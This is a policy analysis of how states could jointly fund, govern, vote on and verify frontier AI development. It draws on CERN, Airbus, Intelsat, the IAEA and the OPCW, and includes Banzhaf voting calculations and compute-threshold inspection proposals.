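Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN and Airbus as precedents, though the two shared costs and benefits very differently. Twelve European states founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Members pay in proportion to their national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the budget, but each member has one vote. CERN also tries to spread its contracts so that firms in each member state get a fair share. The scientific results are available to everyone, because CERN's convention rules out military work and requires publication.

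The memo suggests proportional contributions, as at CERN, but with each member's access and licensing rights scaled to its contribution. CERN does not do this with its discoveries, which give members little reason to argue over who benefits most. The members of an AI project, however, would be sharing something with military and commercial value. Belfield makes a similar point about CERN, but likes that it grew by building one machine at a time and deciding separately whether to fund each. An AI project could limit its losses the same way.

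Airbus is a closer match here because its members wanted to sell a product. French and German companies founded the consortium in 1970, and a Spanish company soon joined. After British Aerospace joined in 1979, the French and German partners each held 37.9 per cent, the British 20 per cent and the Spanish 4.2 per cent. Factory work roughly followed these shares, with the wings made in Britain and much of the fuselage in Germany. Governments lent money to develop each aircraft and recovered it from sales. Leicht proposes a similar arrangement, in which the public takes the early risk and owns the resulting company. A member that left early would lose its stake.

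Training an AI model is harder to divide among members than building an aircraft. In one experiment that Belfield cites, training a small model across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. Members could instead divide related work, such as preparing data, testing the model and running it for customers. But they would have to accept that only one or a few of them could have the main computing cluster.

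Airbus also shows that a project can succeed while relying on a rival's home country for a vital part. Its first aircraft, the A300, flew with American engines. The US government allowed their sale, but it might not allow the sale of chips for a project meant to end dependence on American AI. Airbus also took 33 years, until 2003, to deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing, and an AI project that took that long to catch up would be too slow to be useful to the governments that paid for it.

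### Belfield's American-led partnership

Belfield proposes a public-private partnership in which the United States, its democratic allies and the leading AI companies would share the cost of training frontier models. He would put the United States in charge to avoid a conflict with it. His main precedent is the F-35 fighter, an American-led programme that allies joined at one of three levels. Allies at higher levels paid more and got more technology, more chances to bid for work and earlier delivery. Belfield acknowledges the programme's notorious delays and cost overruns.

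The clusters would be in the United States, which would provide their security. Belfield considers joint voting but thinks the United States would more likely decide after consulting the others, who could protest or leave. Allies could use the models remotely, or licensed organisations in each country could hold copies of the weights, with monitoring to stop them from sharing the model or training it to be dangerous. An ally would much prefer to hold a copy, since the United States could cut off remote access overnight, as it did to foreign users in June 2026.

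| Plan | Who controls the models | Who may use them | Where the main computers are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Appointed leaders, overseen by member states | Members, on terms they agree | Member states |
| Moonshot (Leicht) | A company that member governments mostly own | Members first; other paying states get lesser rights | Several member states |
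| Allied partnership (Belfield) | The US government, after consulting allies and companies | The United States first, then allies | United States |
| Computing for access (Leicht) | American companies | Customers in the host country, on the same terms as Americans | Data centres in the host country serve customers; training can stay in the United States |

Belfield compares his partnership with a private project and a purely American one. He ranks it best on legitimacy, safety and the risk of conflict, but last on feasibility. It has come to look even less feasible since 2024. He expected costs to push the US government to share them with allies, but American companies have so far found the money themselves. The allies' place in the chip supply chain is a stronger asset than their money, and Belfield thinks the threat of a rival project without the United States could help them get into an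 American one. But he calls that rival project very much a second-best option, since Japan and South Korea rely on American protection.

### Data centres in exchange for access

The option Leicht prefers is much cheaper. A country would build data centres quickly, offer them to American AI companies for serving customers, and demand in return that any model sold in the United States also be sold in that country. In the interview, he advised making these deals with companies rather than with the US government. If the government later tried to cut off foreign access, companies with large investments abroad would lobby for exemptions.

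*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This strategy depends on access to frontier AI, and Forethought, a research organisation, also wants middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies. Chatham House recommends partnerships with AI companies alongside investment in people and research, but warns against giving up control of promising firms, as Britain did when Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

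The export control order of June 2026 is a hard test for this strategy. It would have overridden a host country's contract too, and it lasted more than two weeks even though Anthropic had also lost its American customers and so had strong reason to lobby against it. Foreign data centres would probably help more against a permanent ban on foreigners, which an American company might otherwise accept.

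The host's leverage also depends on how easily the company could go elsewhere. Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract the same developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A host would have the most leverage where American power shortages leave companies with few alternatives, and before it has spent money on construction. It should also ask for more than the right to buy, because equal commercial terms would not let its AI security institute test a model before release. The contract would have to grant that right separately.

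### Would another developer make competition worse?

Building another frontier model could make AI more dangerous. Pressure from rivals leaves developers less time for testing, and a new developer would add to that pressure. Spies would also have another set of weights to steal. Belfield argues that companies race because of competition, investors and limited cash, and that a single allied project with a clear lead could be more careful. By the same reasoning, a separate bridge-power project would make the race worse. But Belfield's solution would put most frontier development under one government's control.

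Abecassis and colleagues reply that a public project need not chase quarterly profits. They add that it could attract researchers who dislike secrecy, and that other developers might have to improve their practices to keep such researchers. This is possible, but the project would also have reason to hurry, because its purpose is to keep members from falling behind and ministers who had spent hundreds of billions would not welcome a delay.

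In its first years, the project would probably have little effect on the race, because OpenAI and Anthropic already respond to each other and would not fear a newcomer far behind them. The danger would grow as the project caught up. Any agreement to slow down would then need the consent of one more developer, though the bridge powers would also have something to offer in the negotiations. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research, according to IFP.

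The founding members could reduce the risk by requiring outside tests before each release and promising to slow down if the leading American and Chinese developers did the same. That promise would be much easier to make before the project had a model of its own.

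## Voting, control and legal form

Governments that put money and staff into a joint body have to agree on who can spend the money and who can order a project to stop. The United States has most of the leading models outside China and would want a matching degree of control. Its allies would want enough say to make joining worthwhile. The number of votes a government has is a poor guide to its influence, which also depends on how many votes a decision needs and who can block it.

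### Five choices in designing an institution

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argued in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that states design institutions to serve their own goals, and that the designs differ because the problems differ. They describe an institution by five features. Membership is who may join, and scope is which issues the institution covers. Centralisation is how much a single body does for all members, such as collecting information or judging disputes. Control is how members make decisions, especially how they vote. Flexibility is how the rules cope with new circumstances, for instance through an escape clause that lets a member suspend an obligation in a crisis.

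Sixteen conjectures link these features to the problems that states face. Each predicts how one feature will change as one problem gets worse, all else being equal. AI raises most of these problems at once.

| Problem | Example in AI | Predicted design |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the state of the world | Nobody knows what the next model will be able to do | Shared information, more control for each member, flexible rules |
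| Uncertainty about behaviour | A state could train a model in secret | More centralisation |
| Uncertainty about preferences | A member might want test results for its own weapons | Stricter membership |
| Temptation to cheat | A state that ignores a limit could take the lead | Stricter membership, wider scope, more centralisation |
| Disputes over who gains | Several allies want a new model first | Wider membership, wider scope, more flexibility |
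| Many members | Ten or more governments take part | Wider scope, more centralisation, less control for each member, less flexibility |
| Unequal members | Most of the models come from one country | Unequal control |

Some of these predictions conflict. The temptation to cheat favors admitting few members, while disputes over gains favor admitting more, because a larger group has more ways to balance one member's losses against another's. Koremenos and colleagues suggest dealing with one problem through the membership rule and the other by widening the scope. For example, an AI coalition could keep its secret tests within a small group and offer a larger group chips or models in return for safeguards.

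The predictions about control also conflict. Uncertainty makes every state want a veto, in case a decision turns out badly. Inequality among members leads the largest to demand more control than the rest. The United States could get both a veto and most of the votes. A small member might have to settle for an escape clause, which lets it opt out of a decision without blocking it for the others.

A veto is a safeguard only if it is safe for the joint body to do nothing. If companies may release a model unless the body objects, a member can veto the objection and allow the release. The same veto keeps the model off the market if companies need the body's approval first. Members should therefore settle what happens when they fail to agree before they argue about who gets a veto.

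These conjectures predict what self-interested states will choose, which may not be what makes AI safest. In *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, Roger (2016) calls explanations of this kind "weak and incomplete" accounts of why states increasingly choose informal organisations. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally derived the conjectures and that each one leaves out how the problems interact. Their warning that founding choices last is better supported. Germany and Japan still have no permanent seat on the UN Security Council because of a decision made in 1944–45. Voting shares based on America's lead in AI could similarly outlast that lead.

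### How Intelsat limited its largest member

Intelsat, founded in 1964, owned and ran a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents it as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. The United States had the money and technology to build the satellites alone. It wanted partners because it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence in developing countries, and because the system needed ground stations in other countries, which those countries had to build or let Americans build. European governments considered threatening to set up a rival system, but lacked the technology.

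Each member's votes equalled its share of the investment. Negotiators based the first shares on estimates of international telephone traffic, and the American estimate also included long domestic calls to places such as Hawaii. The treaty text, Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the United States 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Canada 3.75. (Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 per cent.)

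The governing committee had to try to act unanimously. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast could decide ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone. But a meeting was valid only if other members with at least 8.5 votes also attended.

Fourteen kinds of decision, including the budget, the choice of satellites and large contracts, needed at least 12.5 votes in addition to the American ones. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so the United States also needed some support from Europe. To stop Europe from blocking the first satellites indefinitely, the requirement fell to 8.5 for some of these decisions if the committee had not agreed within sixty days. The United States could then go ahead with the support of those three countries alone.

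The agreement limited new members to a combined 17 per cent of the shares, and existing members' shares shrank in proportion as new ones joined. The American share could therefore fall no lower than about 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83). In return, the United States agreed that these terms would be temporary. The committee had to report on a permanent arrangement by the start of 1969, and Washington had to call a conference within three months of the report. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system. It also required the American company that managed the satellites to hand over that job by 1979.

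Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969. In practice its members took most decisions unanimously, but the formal voting thresholds still mattered because everyone knew they would decide the matter if talks failed. Forethought concludes that a dominant state can keep primary control and still give its allies real influence. But the United States needed foreign ground stations to complete the satellite network, whereas an American AI company can serve foreign customers over the internet from computers at home. The allies' best equivalent to the ground stations is their place in the chip supply chain.

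### Equal votes on the IAEA Board

The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors has 35 members with one vote each. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, chosen partly to cover every region, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. The budget needs a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, and most other decisions need a simple majority. No member has a veto, so in June 2025 the Board was able to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against.

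The United States pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget but has one vote in 35. Its influence comes largely from money, intelligence and the possibility that it will leave. In 1982 it suspended its participation for some months after the agency's General Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials.

An AI body could give technically advanced states near-permanent seats, as the IAEA's Board of Governors does. The United States would find equal votes harder to accept, because a majority of its allies could then decide what the body says about an American company's unreleased model. The United States could respond by withholding models, which would hurt a testing body much more than losing a vote would hurt the United States.

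### Counting who can change the result

The Banzhaf measure, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, shows how much power a voting rule gives each member. It starts from a list of all the groups of members that could pass a decision. A member is decisive in a group if the group would fail without it. The member's share of power is the number of groups in which it is decisive, *c*ᵢ, divided by the total for all members:

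βᵢ = cᵢ / Σ cⱼ

In a hypothetical coalition of five members with 50, 15, 15, 10 and 10 votes, a decision needs more than 50. The largest member has a veto, because the other four have only 50 votes between them. It can pass a decision with any one or more of them, so there are 15 winning groups, and it is decisive in all of them. Each smaller member is decisive only once, when it is the largest member's sole partner, which brings the total to 19 decisive positions.

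If at least three members must also agree, the largest member needs two or more partners, and there are 11 ways to choose them. Six of the resulting groups have exactly three members, including the largest, so the decision would fail if any one of them withdrew. Each smaller member belongs to three of these six groups.

| Member | Decisive positions, votes only | Share of power | Decisive positions, three members needed | Share of power |
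|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one with 50 votes | 15 of 19 | 79% | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Each with 15 votes | 1 of 19 | 5% | 3 of 23 | 13% |
| Each with 10 votes | 1 of 19 | 5% | 3 of 23 | 13% |

Under both rules, a government that paid for 15 votes would have no more power than one that paid for 10. The three-member requirement more than doubles the power of every small member, though the largest keeps its veto. It also makes decisions somewhat harder to reach, since 11 of the 32 ways in which five members can vote yes or no pass a decision under the second rule, compared with 15 under the first.

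In 1958, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of the European Economic Community, but it could not affect the outcome of decisions that needed only 12 votes. The other five members all had even numbers of votes, so their votes could never add up to 11, the only total that Luxembourg could raise to 12. Some decisions also needed the agreement of at least four of the six members. Luxembourg could be decisive on these, because France, West Germany and Italy together had 12 votes but needed a fourth country.

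The Banzhaf measure treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but allies often vote together. If the four small members in the example always voted together, the body would in effect have two members with 50 votes each, and neither could act without the other. The measure also does not account for threats to leave or to withhold money. It is most useful before members sign, for finding any whose votes could never change the outcome.

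### A 52 per cent share

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's rules to AI. The founding members would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agree not to train their own frontier models, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. The note says that its specifics are almost certainly wrong.

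Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. On those decisions, it would hold 100 per cent of the power by the Banzhaf measure, leaving the other members with none. In the five-member example, moving one vote to the largest member would also give that member all the power.

Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The second condition would probably protect the allies more than the first. Companies could buy equity but not vote with it. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the count left their shares out, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points (67.5 per cent), just over two-thirds, but would still need five other founders to agree.

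A vote is of little use if the largest member can ignore the result. The plan would therefore divide the encrypted model weights among the founders, if this proves technically feasible, so that nobody could run the model unless two-thirds of them agreed. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down all the data centres. Before building the switches, the founders would need to decide whether a leader could use them alone, because that would in effect give each country a veto over running the model, regardless of the voting rules.

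A body that only tests models needs much weaker safeguards, and could use different rules for different decisions. Any two members might be enough to warn the others, because a false alarm usually does less harm than failing to warn them. An order to stop a training run would need broader support, as the council in the proposed agreement to prevent superintelligence would presumably find. Intelsat's falling threshold is also worth copying, but a wait of a few days would be more sensible than sixty when a model is dangerous.

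### From memorandum to treaty

The members also have to choose a legal form, which affects how soon the body can start, whether courts can interfere with it and how easily a member's new government can withdraw. Immunity here means protection from lawsuits and searches in the members' own countries.

| Form | Speed | Immunity | After a change of government | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum | Weeks or months | None | A new government can ignore it | At any time |
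| Executive agreement | Months, sometimes longer | Only if the text or national law grants it | Binding, but a new president can usually leave | After the notice period |
| Treaty organisation | Usually years | Normally yes | Harder to abandon, especially if a statute protects it | After the notice period, with debts to settle |
| Non-profit body | Weeks or months | None, unless the host state grants it | The body survives if its funding does | Members stop paying or give up their seats |

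A memorandum works for two institutes that want to compare tests, as the British and American institutes did in 2024. It does not create an organisation that could hire staff or hold a model. A new government can end the cooperation without renouncing the memorandum, because officials can stop sharing information.

An executive agreement is a binding international agreement that an American president makes without the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty needs. The United States joined Intelsat's temporary agreement this way. That agreement took effect on 20 August 1964, the day it opened for signature, because it needed only two governments' signatures. A president can also leave easily, as with the Paris climate agreement, which the United States joined in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The first departure took more than three years from the announcement,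 because the agreement barred early withdrawal, and the second took one year. A long notice period can therefore keep a member in until after an election, but it can't stop a president who is determined to leave.

Treaty organisations take longer to set up. The IAEA opened three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it. Intelsat's permanent agreement took four years from the first conference. It came into force only sixty days after two-thirds of the existing members had joined, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981). Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) suggests starting with a framework convention and adding obligations in later protocols. This is quicker, but the states that most need to accept a protocol may refuse to sign it.

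Even a treaty approved by the Senate may not last. In 2019, President Trump withdrew the United States from a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles after giving six months' notice. In 2023, Congress passed a law that forbids the president to withdraw the country from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. An AI body could ask for similar protection, although no court has yet decided whether such a law binds the president.

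Immunity is the main practical advantage of a treaty organisation. A company could not sue the evaluators for calling its model dangerous, and no member's police could search their files for a foreign competitor's secrets. But a company whose secrets leaked could not sue either, so the treaty would need to offer arbitration or compensation. The treaty should also specify how far the immunity extends, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that international organisations can be sued over commercial activities, much as foreign governments can, unless their charters grant broader immunity.

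Intelsat began with little legal protection. Its temporary agreements did not explicitly grant it any immunity, according to a paper in *Comsat and Intelsat Miscellaneous Materials, 1968-1969*, an archive file. An agent signed contracts for the group, and the members took on the resulting rights and obligations in proportion to their shares (*Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements*, 1969). That was tolerable for renting out satellite capacity, but a government with an 8 per cent share in an AI body might be less willing to owe 8 per cent of the damages if a model were stolen. The partners in the International Space Station deal with a similar risk by agreeing not to sue one another, but such a waiver would not cover claims by companies.

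A non-profit body can start quickly because its founders only have to register it under one country's law, but it then has to obey that law. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates internet addresses, has to comply with American sanctions. An evaluator with the same legal form would have had no protection from the export control order of June 2026. A host state can grant a non-profit immunities like those of an international organisation, as Switzerland did in 2009 for the vaccine alliance Gavi, a Swiss foundation. However, immunity would not have restored the evaluator's access to Anthropic's models, because the order bound the company.

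*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes ordinary companies with shareholders in many countries as an alternative to a body like Intelsat. The case for this model is strongest if AGI arrives soon, since companies already exist and a treaty might come too late. But foreign shareholders could not stop their company from obeying an American order, and the model depends on governments agreeing not to seize what investors have paid for.

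A country leaving Intelsat gave three months' notice, paid what it owed and contributed to the future cost of contracts already signed. Withdrawal would be a bigger problem for an AI body that holds secrets, because a departing country would take its knowledge of other members' models and test methods with it. The founding agreement should therefore end a member's access to new secrets on the day it gives notice, require it to return or destroy any model weights it holds, and keep it bound to secrecy after it leaves.

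Intelsat's sequence is sensible to copy. The members could start with an executive agreement that commits them to negotiate permanent terms by a fixed date, and postpone the treaty until the body needs to hold dangerous models itself. Without that date, the United States might have little reason to reopen terms that favour it.

### One central body or several

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international regimes to examine whether a single organisation should govern AI. They argued that one body would have more political weight and would save governments the cost of attending many separate meetings, which matters most to poorer states with few diplomats. But a central body can be slow and, if badly designed, hard to replace. It also has to choose between strict rules that few states accept and weaker rules that many accept. They concluded that a well-designed central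 body could be beneficial, but that a bad one might be worse than having several.

They were less sure about forum shopping, in which a state takes an issue to whichever body suits it best. In an example from Koremenos and colleagues, the countries that generate most patents moved intellectual property from the World Intellectual Property Organization to the World Trade Organization, which had better means of enforcement. Those countries got stronger rules, but states that preferred the old forum lost influence. In AI, a government that disliked strict testing could do the reverse and choose a body that required less.

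For now, AI has what scholars call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compare fifteen AI agreements, laws and bodies, and cite an earlier inventory of more than a hundred. They score each out of five, giving one point apiece for a published founding document, a permanent office, its own funding, a fixed voting procedure and clear limits on membership. The EU AI Act scores five and the network of AI safety institutes scores three. WAICO, which was still a Chinese proposal when they wrote, scores one.

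Völkerrechtsblog's article favours a central treaty organisation. It argues that companies now gravitate to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules, face conflicting requirements and can exploit gaps between the rules. The organisation would have a common council, but separate projects, including one for testing frontier models, would have their own protocols and voting rules, which makes the design less centralised than it first appears.

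A single body makes the most sense for tasks that gaps or duplication would defeat. If two bodies kept registers of advanced chips, each could assume that the other was tracking a shipment, and a company reporting a break-in needs to know whom to call. Testing benefits from several independent institutes, since one may find a fault that the others missed, and if one loses its access or political support, the others can carry on. They can still agree on common formats for their results, so that a company does not have to prepare the same evidence again for each institute.

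## Checking compliance and responding to violations

A testing institute that is refused access to one model can announce the refusal and test another. An inspectorate has less room for failure, because a single hidden data centre can make all its other findings worthless. Unlike an advisory body, it therefore needs a complete list of what to check and the right to enter sites even when the owner objects. Its members must also agree in advance on what counts as a breach and who acts on the inspectors' report.

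Nobody yet checks compliance with AI rules or responds to violations. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures for how much computing they used, with no independent technical way to check them. Most proposals for filling this gap borrow from the inspectorates for nuclear material and chemical weapons.

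### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

Checking compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty starts with a declaration. A state without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and lists all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. It also supplies the facilities' designs so that the agency can decide where to take measurements and install cameras.

The next step is accounting. The operator of a plant records everything that enters or leaves, and about once a year measures what is there. Inspectors can then calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

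MUF = (B + A − R) − E

Here *B* is the opening stock, *A* the additions, *R* the removals and *E* the closing stock as measured. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50, ships 40 and then measures 107, 3 kg is unaccounted for. That doesn't prove theft, because instrument errors or material stuck in pipes could also explain the gap. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. In a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent comes to 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth, so accounting alone cannot rule out a diversion.

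Inspectors therefore also visit to count and weigh items, take samples, and attach seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. The agency has more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals around the world, according to figures quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

These checks originally covered little beyond what a state had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared material. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, often at a day's notice, and lets them swab surfaces for traces of undeclared work. Each state chooses whether to accept the protocol.

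If IAEA inspectors find a problem, the director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which decides whether the state has broken its obligations. The Board can then refer the case to the UN Security Council. The IAEA can withdraw its own technical help, but only the Council can order sanctions or authorise force.

In 1992, samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in North Korea did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated. The agency asked to inspect two more sites, partly because of American satellite pictures. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April 1993 the IAEA's Board referred the case to the UN Security Council, which urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 to 2002, but North Korea left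 the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, fourteen years after inspectors found the discrepancy.

### Chemical weapons inspections and the right to demand one

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began work in 1997. Its members declare their chemical weapons and former weapons factories, then destroy them while inspectors watch. The United States had destroyed the last declared stockpile by July 2023. An AI agreement would be harder to verify because, unlike a destroyed weapon, a chip doing permitted work can later be used for forbidden work.

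The OPCW's work in the chemical industry is a closer comparison, since some chemicals go into both weapons and ordinary products. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts these chemicals into three lists, with the tightest rules for those that have few peaceful uses. Inspectors visit only some of the private plants that handle the rest. An AI inspectorate could sort data centres similarly and spend most of its time on those that can train frontier models.

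Any member of the OPCW can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The host may cover sensitive equipment but may not refuse the inspection. The organisation's 41-member Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of the council's members vote against it within twelve hours. On paper this is one of the strongest inspection rights in arms control, but no member used it in the convention's first quarter-century. Governments may fear the embarrassment of a search that finds nothing, or that the other state will demand an inspection in return.

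Syria joined the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and inspectors oversaw the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Investigators later concluded that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons again. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the joint UN and OPCW team that had reached this conclusion. The next year, the OPCW's members gave the organisation its own power to identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. By then the OPCW could readily establish what had happened, but it could do little more than publish its findings.

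### What inspectors could count in AI

Inspectors can count chips, measure electricity and estimate the size of a training run. The number of operations in a run, *C*, is:

C = N × r × u × t

*N* is the number of chips, *r* each chip's top speed in operations per second, *u* the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, and *t* the length of the run in seconds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at half their top speed. Sixteen of them would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, the point at which the agreement would ban a run. The table shows the times for larger clusters, calculated the same way, alongside the draft's estimates of how easily governments could find those clusters.

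| H100 chips in one cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How easily governments could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | The draft leaves clusters of this size unmonitored |
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easily |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easily |

Large clusters lose some speed in practice, so the last two times are underestimates. A cluster of about 1,000 chips is the most difficult case, because it might escape notice and could still exceed the limit in under two weeks.

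Capabilities leave far fewer traces. Researchers keep finding better training methods, which by one estimate cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ now. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress. A few people can develop an idea like that, and satellites can't detect it. Ansari adds that developers can improve a model after its main training run, or let it compute for longer when it answers a question, and a limit on training operations misses much of this.

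Ansari rates twenty hardware-related methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by how ready they are for use. Several appear at more than one readiness level because a simple version works before a secure one does.

| Readiness | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, power meters, trade data, visits to data centres, export controls | Each covers only part of the picture |
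| Near term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, software that confirms a chip's location | Companies or governments have to coordinate |
| Needs research | Secure meters on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, built-in off-switches | No version yet that could withstand a determined state |
| Speculative | Large runs that start only with several governments' cryptographic approval; networking limits built into chips | No prototype |

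The third row contains most of the methods that a treaty between rivals would especially need. Nvidia's H100, for example, already has counters that record operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and they would not stop an owner from tampering with the count. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between eighteen months and four years to develop secure meters, and that replacing enough old chips with new ones would take another four years. If work began in January 2027, the meters would come into wide use between mid-2032 and 2035.

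Even the methods that work now can produce many false alarms. Software that looks at power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but on systems whose users were not trying to hide anything. Suppose it misclassifies 5 per cent of training jobs and 5 per cent of other jobs, and that 10 of 1,000 computing jobs are AI training. It will flag nine or ten of the training jobs and about fifty of the others, so only about one alarm in six will be correct. Inspectors could use the software to decide where to look, but its alarms alone would hardly justify sanctions.

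Inspectors outside a data centre could measure its heat and power use, but could not tell a climate simulation from a training run. For that they would have to go inside, where the trade secrets are. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's former missile factories, where they could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles but not enter the buildings. Some researchers propose that AI developers save snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors could repeat parts of the run on a computer that both sides trust. The full model would not have to leave the developer's control, but the protocols are not ready.

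Ansari argues that the hardware only needs to show inspectors that somebody has tried to break into it, not keep everyone out. The IAEA's seals work the same way. This standard is sensible for a state that fears exposure, but a broken seal matters much less to a state that has already decided to leave the agreement.

### Belfield's international agency

Belfield's International AI Agency, which the Secure Chips Agreement would support, would build on national regulators. Each country would at first require companies to give notice of frontier training runs, and later to make a case before each run that it is acceptably safe. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft, and large data centres would report how customers use them. Independent evaluators would test models before release. The agency would turn these national rules into common standards and check that members follow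 them. It would also help members gain access to AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology.

Belfield is not entirely clear about whom the agency would check. He writes that it would certify states' regulatory systems, but also that it would monitor companies and data centres itself. He contrasts this with a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify only jurisdictions, much as the civil aviation body ICAO audits national authorities. He sees the two approaches as points on a spectrum, however.

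An international agency could certify national regulators or inspect AI sites itself. Certification requires few inspectors and exposes few trade secrets, but a government that wants to cheat controls its own regulator. Direct inspection deals with that problem but requires many more inspectors and exposes more trade secrets. The agency could begin by certifying regulators and add spot checks of a few large sites each year, which would at least make it risky for a regulator to cover for a favored domestic company.

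Belfield expects the agency to grow in five phases. National institutes test models, then share methods through the Network, and governments turn the results into standards at AI summits. Monitoring and data centre inspections come last. Institutes and the Network have made real progress on the first two phases, but monitoring has barely begun. Officials could start it at very little expense by comparing what companies have promised in their published safety policies with what they did. For instance, they could check whether a model had the protection against theft that its developer had said it would need. They could do the same for the White House accord of September 2026 without new hardware or a treaty.

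Inspectors would eventually visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Belfield finds the IAEA's history encouraging because its first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. But the IAEA took about thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections, which is a very long time in AI.

He also thinks the agency is more likely to consist of American allies than to include China. Such an agency could usefully reassure its members that none of them was gaining business by cutting corners, but it would tell them little about a secret project in a country that had not joined.

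### A draft agreement between the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025, proposes an agreement that would start with the two main rivals. It would stop anyone from building superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades. Aaron Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

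The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which others could join later. The Council would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, approve training methods and set detailed rules, subject to a veto by any Council member. Its director-general could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

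| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No notice or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance notice, access to code and data, approved methods only, written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of existing models above 10²³ | Ban |

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the computing that the limit would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the level they expect to be dangerous, partly to leave a margin for better training methods.

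Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to inspection. Owners would keep their chips and could still offer customers services that run on existing models, such as ChatGPT. Governments would also have to ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips, because limits on computing power would otherwise stop working within a few years.

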